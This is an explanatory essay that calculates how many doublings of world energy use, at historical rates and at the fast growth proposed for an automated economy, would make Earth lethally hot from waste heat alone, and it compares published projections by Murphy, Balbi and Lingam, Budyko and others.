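# How many doublings separate today's energy use from a lethally hot Earth

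## The question and the arithmetic it needs

Waste heat is the heat that people release when they use energy, whether in cars, furnaces, power stations or computers. Spread over the whole planet, it amounts to almost nothing today, but world energy use has grown by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year for about a century. Earth can lose extra heat only by radiating it to space, and its surface has to warm to radiate more. If the growth went on long enough, the surface would become too hot for people to survive. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in 1969, and several physicists and astrobiologists have done the calculation since.

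Estimates of when growing energy use would make Earth lethally hot usually come out in centuries. In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes growth of 2.3 percent a year and calculates that the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Starting from today's 20 terawatts, that is about 13.4 doublings of energy use (own arithmetic), each taking about 30 years. The doubling time depends on the assumed growth rate, not on the physics of heat. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If energy use kept pace with output, the same 13.4 doublings would take 13.4 years, or about four and a half years at one doubling every four months.

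### Power, energy and heat

Energy is measured in joules. Power is energy per unit of time, and one watt of power is one joule per second. A human body gives off about 100 watts, according to the web textbook chapter *Exponential Growth*. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts.

World energy use is often reported as an amount per year, which is a power and can be expressed in watts. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put primary energy use (energy as it comes from nature, before conversion losses) at 180,000 terawatt-hours for 2022. Dividing by the 8,766 hours in a year gives 20.5 TW, roughly the 20 TW above. Divided among eight billion people, 20 TW is 2,500 watts each, as much heat as 25 human bodies give off, day and night (own arithmetic).

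Earth loses heat to space as radiation, so the temperature at which it settles depends on power, the rate at which people add heat, and not on the total they have added over time.

Nearly all the energy people use ends as heat. Engineers use "waste heat" for only the part that a machine fails to turn into useful work, which Balbi and Lingam put at half or more of the energy the world's machines take in. The useful work also becomes heat, but later. On his blog Do the Math, Murphy gives the examples of a hammer, which heats the nail it pounds, and a car, which stirs the air into eddies that shrink until friction turns their motion into heat. A refrigerator releases more heat at the back than it removes from the food. The exceptions are light or radio waves beamed into space and energy that is stored, for instance in the raised weight of a building, which becomes heat when the building comes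 down. Murphy considers these too small to matter and counts 100 percent of energy use as heat. Balbi and Lingam do nearly the same.

A more efficient machine gets more use out of each joule, but the joule still produces the same amount of heat. Efficiency therefore keeps the planet cooler only if people then use fewer joules or increase their use more slowly.

Sunlight is an exception. A solar panel in a field absorbs light that would mostly have warmed the field anyway, so the heat its electricity eventually becomes is heat Earth was already going to receive. The panel adds heat only because it is darker than the ground it covers and absorbs light that would have been reflected to space. For a perfectly black panel on a planet that reflects 30 percent of its sunlight, the added heat is 30 percent of the power collected, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. They also allow that wind,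 hydroelectric and tidal power may add no direct heat. All the energy from coal, oil, gas, fission and fusion counts as added heat, as does the energy that collectors in space send down from sunlight that would otherwise have missed Earth.

*Exponential Growth* adds human power to ordinary sunlight and notes that this would be double counting if the human power were itself solar. It answers that steady growth would use up the sunlight falling on Earth within a few centuries. Any further growth would then have to come from another source, and all of that source's heat would be added to the heat from sunlight. This seems right if growth continues, but it doesn't show that growth will continue.

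### How Earth loses the heat

Earth loses heat to space only by radiation, because there is no air or water around it to carry heat away. At Earth's temperature, this radiation is mostly infrared. The power radiated rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, which physicists measure in kelvins (K) from absolute zero, about −273 °C. Doubling the absolute temperature therefore multiplies the radiation by sixteen. Earth's surface averages 288 K, or 15 °C, and a rise of 1 percent, a little under three degrees, lets the planet shed about 4 percent more heat (own arithmetic, with the atmosphere unchanged).

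When people add heat, the surface warms until it reaches the equilibrium temperature, at which Earth again loses heat as fast as it gains it. Earth absorbs about 121,500 TW of sunlight, about six thousand times the power people now use, so today's waste heat raises the equilibrium temperature by about a hundredth of a degree (own arithmetic).

Waste heat warms the Earth separately from the greenhouse effect. Greenhouse gases reduce the outflow of heat by stopping most of the surface's infrared from escaping directly, and without them the average temperature would be 33 degrees lower. Carbon dioxide from fuel strengthens that effect. Waste heat adds to the inflow, and would do so even if people had added no carbon to the atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam put waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface at present, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added.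 Murphy says explicitly that he does not mean to rank waste heat above climate change as a problem.

They differ in the long run because only the greenhouse part has a known cure. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) points out that a society that stopped emitting greenhouse gases could still produce too much heat from any non-renewable energy source. Balbi and Lingam likewise find that the warming would persist after a complete switch to zero-carbon energy. A fusion reactor, for example, emits no carbon dioxide, but all the power it produces still warms the planet.

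### From a growth rate to a doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. It always takes the same time to double, called the doubling time, whatever its size. The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), thought every American should learn how doubling time relates to growth rate. In his example, a quantity growing 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years, quadruples in 28 and reaches eight times its original size in 42.

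The derivation is short. Write the yearly growth as a fraction *r*, so that 5 percent is 0.05. Each year multiplies the quantity by 1 + *r*, and *t* years multiply it by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+r)}$$

For small *r*, ln(1 + *r*) is very nearly *r*, and ln 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is about 0.693/*r*, or 69.3 divided by the growth rate in percent. People round 69.3 to 70 for mental arithmetic, hence the "rule of 70".

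The rule works well for the growth rates of the past and badly for the ones that writers on automation propose (own arithmetic throughout):

| Growth per year | Exact doubling time | Rule of 70 | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 35.0 years | 350 years |
| 2.3% | 30.5 years | 30.4 years | 305 years |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.3 years | 234 years |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 14.0 years | 142 years |
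| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.7 years | 50 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 0.7 years | 10 years |
| 1,500% | 3 months | 17 days | 2.5 years |

At 1,500 percent a year, the rule is wrong by a factor of more than five. For very fast growth, it is simpler to state the doubling time than the percentage.

A growth rate in percent per year can describe either continuous growth or a step once a year. If growth is continuous, the doubling time is exactly 0.693/*r*. Murphy uses this convention when he equates 2.3 percent a year with a factor of ten per century; with yearly steps the factor is 9.7. That difference is too small to matter, but at 15 percent a year the doubling time is 4.6 years with continuous growth and 5.0 years with yearly steps, which can explain slight disagreements between papers.

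### The working formula

The number of doublings between a starting power and a threshold is the doubling count, the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The time to reach the threshold is then

$$\text{time} = \text{doubling count} \times \text{doubling time}, \qquad \text{doubling count} = \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{start}}\right)$$

A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. That takes about 300 years at 2.3 percent growth a year, and ten years at one doubling a year. Going from the 0.04 watts per square metre of waste heat to the 2.7 of the greenhouse gases is a factor of about 68, or about six doublings. That takes some 185 years at 2.3 percent a year and about six years at one doubling a year (own arithmetic).

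*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses the same relation, written as *t* = *k*/*r*, where *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio, or 0.693 times the number of doublings, and *r* is the growth rate. Physics and geometry fix *k*, while *r* depends on what people and their machines do. For a surface at the boiling point, the paper's *k* is about 10, which gives 333 years at 3 percent annual growth and 67 years at 15 percent.

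The estimated time is less sensitive to errors in the starting power or the threshold than to errors in the doubling time. If either the starting power or the threshold is wrong by a factor of two, their ratio is off by a factor of two and the doubling count by exactly one. In the thousandfold example, the count becomes nine or eleven instead of ten, which changes the time by 30 years at 2.3 percent growth, or by one year at a doubling a year. Even a tenfold error changes the count by only 3.3. An error in the doubling time changes the total time proportionally. If the true doubling time is 15 years instead of 30, ten doublings take 150 years instead of 300.

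Published estimates that start from different figures give similar answers. Murphy's original 2011 post started from 12 TW and his later comment from 18 TW. This 50% increase shifts the date by about 18 years in 400 (own arithmetic). Nachtrieb and Smith's *k* of 10 amounts to 14.4 doublings, one more than the 13.4 above, mainly because their balance starts from a planet substantially colder than the real surface average of 288 K.

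Differences in the assumed growth rate have moved the date far more. Budyko wrote in 1969 that, at the growth of his day, human heat would be comparable with the energy coming from the sun in under two hundred years. Murphy puts the same crossing roughly 400 years off. Nachtrieb and Smith give average growth of 2.1 percent a year for 1964 to 2024, which implies about 6 TW in 1969, a third of Murphy's starting power. Reaching 121,500 TW from there takes some 14 doublings. To fit into two centuries, each must take 14 years or less, so Budyko must have assumed growth of at least 5 percent a year (own arithmetic, if by "comparable" he meant roughly equal).

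Balbi and Lingam describe the dependence on the growth rate as "modest" and on the starting power as very weak. "Modest" is fair for the range they plot, 1 to 3 percent a year, where the answer changes by a factor of three, but not for a range from a doubling every 30 years to one every few months, where the answer changes a hundredfold.

The number of doublings changes little with the threshold, so extra room also adds little time. *Exponential Growth* illustrates this with bacteria that double every ten minutes and will fill their jar at midnight. At half past eleven the jar is one-eighth full. A scout then finds three more jars of the same size, which quadruples the colony's space but gives it only twenty more minutes.

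This arithmetic assumes a constant doubling time. If growth speeds up or slows down, the number of doublings is still correct, but the total time is the sum of the lengths of the individual doublings. A projection that starts with 2.3 percent annual growth and later assumes an automated economy has to calculate the time this way.

The calculation runs in this order:

1. Choose the starting power and the power at which the equilibrium temperature becomes lethal. Their ratio gives the doubling count.
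2. Multiply the count by the doubling time of historical growth, about 23 to 35 years.
3. Find out how short the doubling time of an automated economy could be, and whether energy use would double as fast as output.
4. Multiply the same count by those shorter times.
5. Add the delay while the oceans and the ground warm up, since the surface does not reach its equilibrium temperature at once.
6. Ask what could stop the growth before the threshold, from the supply of energy and materials to people's own decisions.

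## Choosing the starting figure and the lethal threshold

The number of doublings depends on how much power people use now and how much would make Earth lethally hot. Statisticians know the present figure to within about ten percent, an error that changes the count by only a small fraction of a doubling. The lethal figure is much less certain because it depends on what counts as lethal and how strongly the climate responds to added heat.

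### The power people use now

The newest official total comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 655 exajoules, 1.3 percent more than in 2024. An exajoule is a billion billion joules. The 2025 total equals about 182,000 terawatt-hours, or an average of 20.8 terawatts (TW) over the year. Spread over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, this is 0.041 watts per square metre (own arithmetic).

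The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives a lower total for the same year, 600 exajoules or 19.0 TW. It covers only commercially traded fuels, including the modern renewables that generate electricity. The two reports differ by less than 1 percent on oil, gas, coal and nuclear power combined. Almost all of the gap is in renewables, where the IEA has about 50 exajoules more. Most of that is probably firewood, charcoal and other solid biomass not sold in markets that statisticians can track.

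Burning firewood makes little difference to the planet's temperature, since an unburned tree rots and releases the same energy as heat. A strict count of added heat would include only energy that would otherwise have stayed in coal, oil, gas and uranium. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), counts waste heat this way and gives 0.028 watts per square metre for 2005. The same count for 2025, calculated here from the IEA's figures, is 17.5 TW, or 0.034 watts per square metre. The strictest and broadest totals are a quarter of a doubling apart, and 20 TW is a fair round number for either.

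For comparison, the greenhouse gases that people have added contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, or about 1,400 TW over the whole planet (own arithmetic). The radioactive rocks of Earth's interior give off about 0.074 watts per square metre, which is also more heat than human activity produces.

The choice between primary and useful energy matters more than the choice of statistics. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the think tank Ember estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* gives roughly the same share for fossil fuels alone. A measure of the energy people put to use would exclude the wasted two-thirds and start from about 7 TW. But the whole supply counts towards the planet's temperature, since nearly all of it ends as heat.

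If engineers eliminated that conversion loss entirely, people could get the same useful energy from a third of the supply. This would delay reaching the threshold by about one and a half doublings, but the gain could be made only once, because no machine can deliver more energy than it takes in.

The statistics suit a heat calculation quite well. The IEA lists nuclear power at 31 exajoules, about three times the electricity that reactors generated in 2025, so the figure includes their waste heat. The Energy Institute counts solar and wind power by the electricity they produce, not by the sunlight or wind they intercept.

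### Data centres as a starting point

A projection about AI could start from data centres alone. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That increase is consistent with the estimate of about 415 terawatt-hours for 2024 in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The 2025 figure equals an average power of 0.055 TW, which is 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and less than 0.3 percent of its primary energy (own arithmetic). The IEA projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, or 0.11 TW, not quite one doubling in five years.

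The choice of start changes the count as follows (own arithmetic from the figures above, with electricity generation from the IEA):

| What is counted, 2025 | Power | Doublings needed to reach 20 TW |
|---|---|---|
| All primary energy (IEA) | 20.8 TW | none |
| Commercially traded energy (Energy Institute) | 19.0 TW | 0.1 |
| Coal, oil, gas and nuclear only | 17.5 TW | 0.2 |
| Useful energy, about a third of supply | 7 TW | 1.5 |
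| All electricity | 3.7 TW | 2.4 |
| Data centres | 0.055 TW | 8.5 |

Only the last row changes the answer much. If data centres' energy use doubled every year while all other use stayed constant, they would need eight and a half years to match the world's present energy use. The total would rise very little for most of that time. A projection that doubles 20 TW from the first year leaves out this period of slow growth.

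The right starting figure depends on what is doubling. Data centres do the computing, but an automated economy would also include mines, smelters, factories and vehicles, most of which already exist and use energy. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. At today's level of use, that is 0.2 to 0.8 TW, several times what data centres consume (own arithmetic).

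So 20 TW is the better starting figure if machines take over the existing economy and all of it then grows. The data-centre figure would suit a separate machine industry that had to build everything it used, starting from the computers. The right figure could lie anywhere between the two, and a reader who expects a slow beginning can add up to eight or nine doublings to each count below.

### From power to temperature

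Balbi and Lingam convert power into temperature with an energy balance for an average square metre of Earth's surface. Sunlight brings it 238 watts, which is the 121,500 TW of absorbed sunlight divided by Earth's area. Human activity brings the waste-heat flux, *Q*. The atmosphere adds infrared from above: in the model, the air absorbs a fraction *ε* of the infrared that the surface emits and sends half of what it absorbs back down. The surface emits σ*T*⁴, where *T* is its absolute temperature and σ is a constant of nature, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At equilibrium, the gains equal the loss:

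$$238 + Q + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon\sigma T^4 = \sigma T^4$$

Moving the atmosphere's share to the right-hand side gives

$$238 + Q = \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\sigma T^4$$

Without waste heat, *Q* is zero and the temperature is *T*₀, or 288 K, so 238 equals (1 − *ε*/2)σ*T*₀⁴. Dividing one equation by the other cancels both *ε* and σ. Writing *P* for the total human power then gives

$$\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^4 = 1+\frac{Q}{238} = 1+\frac{P}{121{,}500\ \text{TW}}$$

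The greenhouse effect matters, but it cancels out of the formula because the model assumes that the atmosphere would block the same fraction of infrared on a hot Earth as it does now. The model also keeps the planet's reflectivity at 30 percent. Neither assumption is quite true, and the greenhouse one fails badly at high temperatures.

To find the power for a given temperature, turn the formula round:

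$$P = 121{,}500\ \text{TW} \times \left[\left(\frac{T}{288}\right)^4 - 1\right]$$

For a warming of 12 K, *T* is 300 K. The ratio 300/288 is 1.0417 and its fourth power is 1.177, so *P* is 0.177 times 121,500 TW, or about 21,500 TW. That is 1,075 times today's 20 TW, or 10.1 doublings.

For modest warming, each degree takes about 1,700 TW. Multiplying the warming by this figure still gives a result within about 6 percent of the full formula at 12 K (own arithmetic). At higher temperatures this method greatly underestimates the heat needed, because each further degree takes more than the last.

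*P* is power from fuels, reactors or collectors in space. It excludes solar panels on the ground because they add less heat per watt delivered. *T* is the equilibrium temperature, which the surface reaches only after a delay.

### Four thresholds

Balbi and Lingam use warmings of about 6 K and 42 K as their thresholds and discuss a third, 12 K. Murphy, and Nachtrieb and Smith, use the boiling point of water. With the formula above, the four work out as follows (own arithmetic):

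| Threshold | Average surface temperature | Human power | Waste-heat flux | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of biodiversity, +6 K | 294 K (21 °C) | 10,500 TW | 21 W/m² | 9.0 |
| Severe heat stress, +12 K | 300 K (27 °C) | 21,500 TW | 42 W/m² | 10.1 |
| Loss of water to space, +42 K | 330 K (57 °C) | 88,000 TW | 172 W/m² | 12.1 |
| Boiling point of water, +85 K | 373 K (100 °C) | 220,000 TW | 432 W/m² | 13.4 |

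The 6 K figure comes from a 2018 study by the ecologists Strona and Bradshaw. Species depend on one another for food and other needs, so one extinction can cause more. According to Balbi and Lingam, Strona and Bradshaw built these dependencies into numerical models and concluded that a rapid warming of about 6 K might collapse biodiversity worldwide. Balbi and Lingam also note that a couple of the great extinctions in the fossil record came with temperature changes of about 10 K. This supports the idea that such warming is disastrous for life, but it fits a threshold of 10 K at least as well as 6 K.

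Of the four thresholds for human survival, 6 K is the least direct, because a collapse of biodiversity would kill people only if harvests and fisheries failed with it. The number of deaths would depend on how well farming could manage without the wild species around it, which a model of extinctions cannot predict.

The 12 K figure is based on the limits of the human body. Warming by that much would raise Earth's average temperature from 15 °C to 27 °C. An average of 27 °C can be lethal because it includes nights, winters, oceans and both poles, and even today's average includes places where summer afternoons pass 45 °C.

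Survival depends on humidity as well as heat. The body constantly produces heat, and in hot air it can lose that heat only by sweating. Sweat cools the skin only if it evaporates, and it evaporates poorly in humid air. Physiologists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce and is measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. When it reaches about 35 °C, roughly the temperature of skin, even a person resting in the shade with a fan can no longer lose body heat and dies within hours.

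Sherwood and Huber applied this reasoning to the whole planet in 2010. According to Balbi and Lingam, they proposed that a warming of 12 K could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and other placental mammals, the group that includes most mammals. Balbi and Lingam also report that a 2021 study by Asseng and colleagues found that more than 10 K of warming would cause heat stress in many species. The agreement is reassuring, and the physiology behind the limit is simple. But the limit applies to large parts of the Earth, not all of it. Some people could survive near the poles, in the mountains or indoors, as long as the air conditioning worked and people could still grow food.

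More recent work suggests that people tolerate less heat than the 35 °C limit implies. In 2022, physiologists at Pennsylvania State University reported tests of young, healthy volunteers in a heated chamber. In humid heat, the volunteers' bodies began to lose control of their temperature at a wet-bulb temperature nearer 31 °C. Older and sicker people presumably tolerate even less. If the worst wet-bulb temperatures rise about as fast as the global average, lowering the limit by four degrees reduces the threshold from 12 K to 8 K. The power needed then falls from 21,500 to 14,000 TW, which reduces the count by only a little over half a doubling, from 10.1 to 9.5 (own arithmetic).

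At about 330 K, Earth would start to lose its oceans. In a warm enough atmosphere, water vapour rises to great heights, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. Planetary scientists call this state a moist greenhouse. Balbi and Lingam chose it as their threshold because it rests on physics and would threaten any life that needs liquid water, whereas the lower thresholds depend on Earth's particular animals and plants. In the climate models they cite, it begins at 330 K, give or take 10 K, which corresponds to 11.6 to 12.5 doublings (own arithmetic). The oceans would take an extremely long time to escape, but people could not survive even the start of this loss, since an average of 57 °C is far beyond what they can tolerate.

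The boiling point is the most exact of the four temperatures but the least meaningful for survival, because people would die well before the Earth reached 100 °C. Even the seas would not boil at that temperature, because steam already in the air would raise the pressure and therefore the boiling point. The advantage of using 100 °C is that nobody would dispute that it is lethal, whereas a reader may doubt that 6 K of warming would destroy an ecosystem.

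Lethal heat stress takes 12 K of warming and boiling water takes 85 K, but the two thresholds are only 3.3 doublings apart. Human power use would have to grow a thousandfold to reach heat stress, and then another tenfold to reach boiling. That last tenfold increase would take about a century at 2.3 percent growth a year, or a little over three years at one doubling a year.

### Checking the model against climate simulations

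Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against simulations, published by the climate scientist Mark Flanner in 2009, of the warming in 2100 from human heat alone. For the continental United States and western Europe, Balbi and Lingam took a waste-heat flux of about 1.2 watts per square metre from his work. Their formula gives 0.36 K of warming for that flux, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K for those regions. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement.

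This test is fairly weak, because the formula describes the whole planet and the comparison is for two regions that use energy very intensively. According to UCAR's page, waste heat is 0.39 watts per square metre in the continental United States and 0.68 in western Europe, against 0.028 for the globe in 2005. Winds carry much of a region's heat away, so it warms less than the formula predicts, while climate feedbacks make it warm more. The two errors may partly cancel. The flux in the test is also less than 3 percent of the 42 watts per square metre that the 12 K threshold requires, so the test cannot show how the climate would behave near the threshold. For small amounts of heat, the formula gives an answer of the right size but errs on the low side.

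### How feedbacks bring the thresholds closer

The formula's temperatures come out low because it leaves out two effects that cause further warming. When the surface warms for any reason, the air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and snow and ice melt to expose darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam therefore advise treating their temperatures as underestimates.

Climate scientists measure the combined strength of these feedbacks by the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3 K and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K. A doubling adds about 3.9 watts per square metre. The formula above would convert this extra heating into only 1.2 K of warming, so on the best estimate the real climate responds about two and a half times as strongly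 (own arithmetic).

If a watt of waste heat has the same effect as a watt of greenhouse warming, the sensitivity gives a corrected threshold. At 3 K for 3.9 watts per square metre, each degree takes 1.3 watts per square metre. Twelve degrees then take just under 16, or about 8,000 TW over the whole planet, instead of 21,500 TW. The results across the likely range are these (own arithmetic):

| Climate sensitivity | Power for +12 K | Doublings from 20 TW | Change from the simple formula |
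|---|---|---|---|
| No feedbacks (simple formula) | 21,500 TW | 10.1 | – |
| 2.5 K | 9,600 TW | 8.9 | 1.2 fewer |
| 3 K | 8,000 TW | 8.6 | 1.4 fewer |
| 4 K | 6,000 TW | 8.2 | 1.8 fewer |

Feedbacks therefore bring severe heat stress one to two doublings closer, and the 6 K threshold moves by about as much. At a sensitivity of 3 K, the Earth reaches that threshold at 4,000 TW, or 7.6 doublings.

These corrected counts are rough. The sensitivity estimates come from warming of a few degrees, and applying them at 12 K assumes that feedbacks stay equally strong on a much hotter planet, when they could well become stronger. Waste heat is also more concentrated in and around cities and industrial regions than greenhouse warming is, and this could shift the response somewhat in either direction.

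Greenhouse gases also bring the thresholds closer more directly, by supplying some of the warming. If they added 3 K to the 288 K baseline, waste heat would have to supply only the remaining 9 K. By the simple formula, that would take 16,000 TW instead of 21,500 TW, which reduces the number of doublings by another 0.4 (own arithmetic).

A fixed greenhouse effect is no longer a reasonable approximation for the two hottest thresholds, because an atmosphere full of water vapour can send only a limited amount of infrared to space, however hot the surface becomes. Standard calculations put this limit at around 300 watts per square metre, about 60 more than Earth emits today. If sunlight and waste heat together exceeded it, the surface would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated. Climate scientists call this a runaway greenhouse. Waste heat would supply the extra 60 watts per square metre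 at roughly 30,000 TW, between ten and eleven doublings from today (own arithmetic, with reflectivity unchanged). The 12.1 doublings for the loss of water and the 13.4 for boiling are therefore upper limits, and the real Earth would probably start warming towards both temperatures at least one doubling earlier.

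## The result at historical growth rates

At the growth rates of the past, energy use would take between two and five centuries to make Earth lethally hot. The table multiplies each doubling count by the doubling times for 2, 2.3 and 3 percent a year (own arithmetic, starting from 20 TW in 2025):

| Threshold | Doublings | Years at 2% | Years at 2.3% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 K | 9.0 | 316 | 275 | 212 |
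| +12 K | 10.1 | 352 | 307 | 236 |
| +12 K, with feedbacks (sensitivity 3 K) | 8.6 | 303 | 263 | 203 |
| +42 K | 12.1 | 424 | 369 | 284 |
| Boiling point, 373 K | 13.4 | 470 | 409 | 315 |

Severe heat stress therefore comes after about 350, 310 or 240 years, and the boiling point after about 470, 410 or 315. Raising the growth rate from 2 to 3 percent brings both dates forward by more than a century.

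Almost all the warming comes at the end. At 2.3 percent annual growth, the surface warms by only 0.1 K in the first century, and the first degree takes 195 years. The next eleven degrees take 112 years (own arithmetic, using the simple formula). People who waited until they could feel the warming would have fewer than four doublings left.

### Published projections

Published projections run from about 75 years to about a thousand, mainly because they use different growth rates and thresholds. The shortest came in 1975 from Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist and an early figure in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He set the limit at 1 K of warming, which he calculated would take 2,100 TW. Assuming growth of 7 percent a year, the pace of Western economies during a boom, he concluded that people would reach the limit in about 2050. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and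 the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) repeated his calculation with four more decades of data. With a limit of 12 K and growth of 2.0 to 2.6 percent a year, it put the date between 2300 and 2400.

Most of that shift comes from the growth rate. Starting from 20 TW, energy use growing 7 percent a year reaches von Hoerner's threshold of 2,100 TW in 69 years. Raising the threshold to 12 K adds 34 years at that rate. Keeping his threshold and lowering the rate to 2 percent adds 166 years (own arithmetic). The 7 percent rate was also badly wrong as a forecast. If it had held since 1975, people would now use about 230 TW, eleven times the real figure.

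Budyko claimed that human heat would rival sunlight in under two centuries, but he gave no growth rate. Arnold (2016), in *Global Warming by Anthropogenic Heat, a Main Problem of Fusion Techniques*, quotes another early warning, based on growth of 4 percent a year, that also gives 200 years. That warning compares human heat only with the radiation balance of the land, which is the sunlight land absorbs minus the infrared it loses. At 4 percent a year, energy use grows about 2,550-fold in two centuries. Starting from the 6 TW of 1969, it would reach some 15,000 TW, enough for nearly 9 K of warming but only an eighth of the sunlight the whole planet absorbs (own arithmetic). If Budyko also meant only the land, he could have assumed 4 percent growth, whereas the whole planet would require 5 percent or more.

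Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Tufts University, published *Long-Term Global Heating From Energy Usage* in 2008. According to Arnold, he calculated 3 K of warming in 280 years at 2 percent growth. Balbi and Lingam cite the same paper for about 10 K in 350 years. Both figures fit a single projection with two different warming thresholds. Starting from 20 TW and growing at 2 percent, the simple formula gives 280 years for 3 K and 343 years for 10 K (own arithmetic). The difference is only 63 years because the extra 7 K takes less than two more doublings. Michael Tobis, on his blog In It for the Gold, estimated about 450 years for 10 K at 1 percent growth. That looks too short, since the formula gives about 680 years at 1 percent, and 450 years would need growth of 1.5 percent.

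Balbi and Lingam put the limit at roughly 1,000 years, compared with Murphy's 400, but they count from about 1800, when people used some 6,000 terawatt-hours a year (0.7 TW), and they allow growth as slow as 1 percent. At that rate, the 6 K threshold comes about 970 years after 1800, while at 2 percent it comes after 490 years, before 2300 (own arithmetic).

The last column of the next table gives every projection the same rate and threshold, 2.3 percent and 12 K, but leaves each its own starting year and power (own arithmetic; "est." marks a starting power estimated here):

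| Projection | Start | Growth per year | Threshold | Published result | +12 K at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budyko, 1969 | 6 TW (est.) | not given | Heat comparable with sunlight | Under 200 years | 2330 |
| Von Hoerner, 1975 | 7.7 TW (est.) | 7% | +1 K | About 2050 | 2325 |
| Chaisson, 2008 | 16 TW (est.) | 2% | +3 K | 280 years | 2325 |
| Murphy, 2011 | 12 TW | 2.3% | Unbearable heat | A few hundred years | 2340 |
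| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 18 TW in 2015 (est.) | 2.0–2.6% | +12 K | 2300–2400 | 2325 |
| Murphy, 2022 | 18 TW | 2.3% | 373 K | Just over 400 years | 2335 |
| Balbi and Lingam | 0.7 TW in 1800 | 1–3% | +6 K and +42 K | About 1,000 years or less from 1800 | 2255 |

Six of the seven dates now fall within 15 years of one another. Balbi and Lingam's is earlier because it is calculated with growth of 2.3 percent a year after 1800. Energy use actually grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year between their starting figure and today's.

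Chaisson and Murphy also used the calculation for different purposes. Chaisson meant his as a warning and argued from it that people should get their energy from sunlight, wind and waves. Murphy offers his as a proof by contradiction. If energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, the surface would reach the boiling point in about 400 years. No economy could survive that, so the growth must end sooner. On Do the Math he calls his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and says that this is the point. *The Outer Limits*, UC San Diego's account of his 2022 comment, adds that the extrapolation is neither realistic nor a prediction.

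According to Arnold, the German nuclear physicist Robert Döpel similarly presented his 1973 projections as cautionary scenarios and concluded that the world must move gradually to constant energy production.

The calculation establishes the longest time that growth at this rate could last. Using it as a forecast would require assuming constant growth, which Murphy rejects.

### How fast energy use has grown

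Murphy plotted US energy use since 1650, including firewood, and found average growth of 2.9 percent a year. He lowered the rate to 2.3 percent for convenience, because at that rate energy use grows tenfold each century.

The historical growth in American energy use is a poor guide to the world's future, because most of it came from population growth. The colonies had about 50,000 people in 1650, by the usual estimates, and the United States had 307 million in 2009. The population therefore grew by 2.4 percent a year, while energy use per person grew by only about half a percent a year (own arithmetic).

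Growth in American energy use has also stopped, at least for now. The US Energy Information Administration puts the country's use at about 94 quadrillion British thermal units in 2024, or 3.1 TW, slightly less than in 2000. Growth of 2.9 percent a year would have doubled it in that time.

World energy use is still growing, though more slowly than it did. Mullan and Haqq-Misra fit a rate of 2.6 percent a year to the period from 1850 to 2015 and 2.0 percent to its last forty years. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, use 1.5 percent for 1970 to 2022. The International Energy Agency's figures are 2.2 percent for 2024 and 1.3 percent for 2025, and it gives an average of 1.3 percent for the decade to 2023. These rates lead to very different dates (own arithmetic, from 20 TW):

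| Record | Growth per year | Years to +12 K |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1650–2009 | 2.9% | 240 |
| World, 1850–2015 | 2.6% | 270 |
| World, 1975–2015 | 2.0% | 350 |
| World, 1970–2022 (Curtis and Lugauer) | 1.5% | 470 |
| World, 1800–2025 (from Balbi and Lingam's start) | 1.5% | 470 |
| World, 2025 | 1.3% | 540 |

The two long world records differ, probably because Mullan and Haqq-Misra's early figures leave out much of the wood that people burned. Their growth rate of 2.6 percent a year up to 2015 implies only about 0.25 TW in 1850, well below Balbi and Lingam's 0.7 TW for 1800. Fossil fuel use grew very fast at first because it started from almost nothing, so a rate that includes those early years overstates how fast total energy use can be expected to grow now.

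Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year over the past half-century, so 2.3 percent is a little high. If growth continued at the rate of roughly the past decade, severe heat stress would arrive in the twenty-sixth century instead. But a single decade is weak evidence for a trend over centuries, and the growth rate has both risen and fallen before.

### Why growth might not stay exponential

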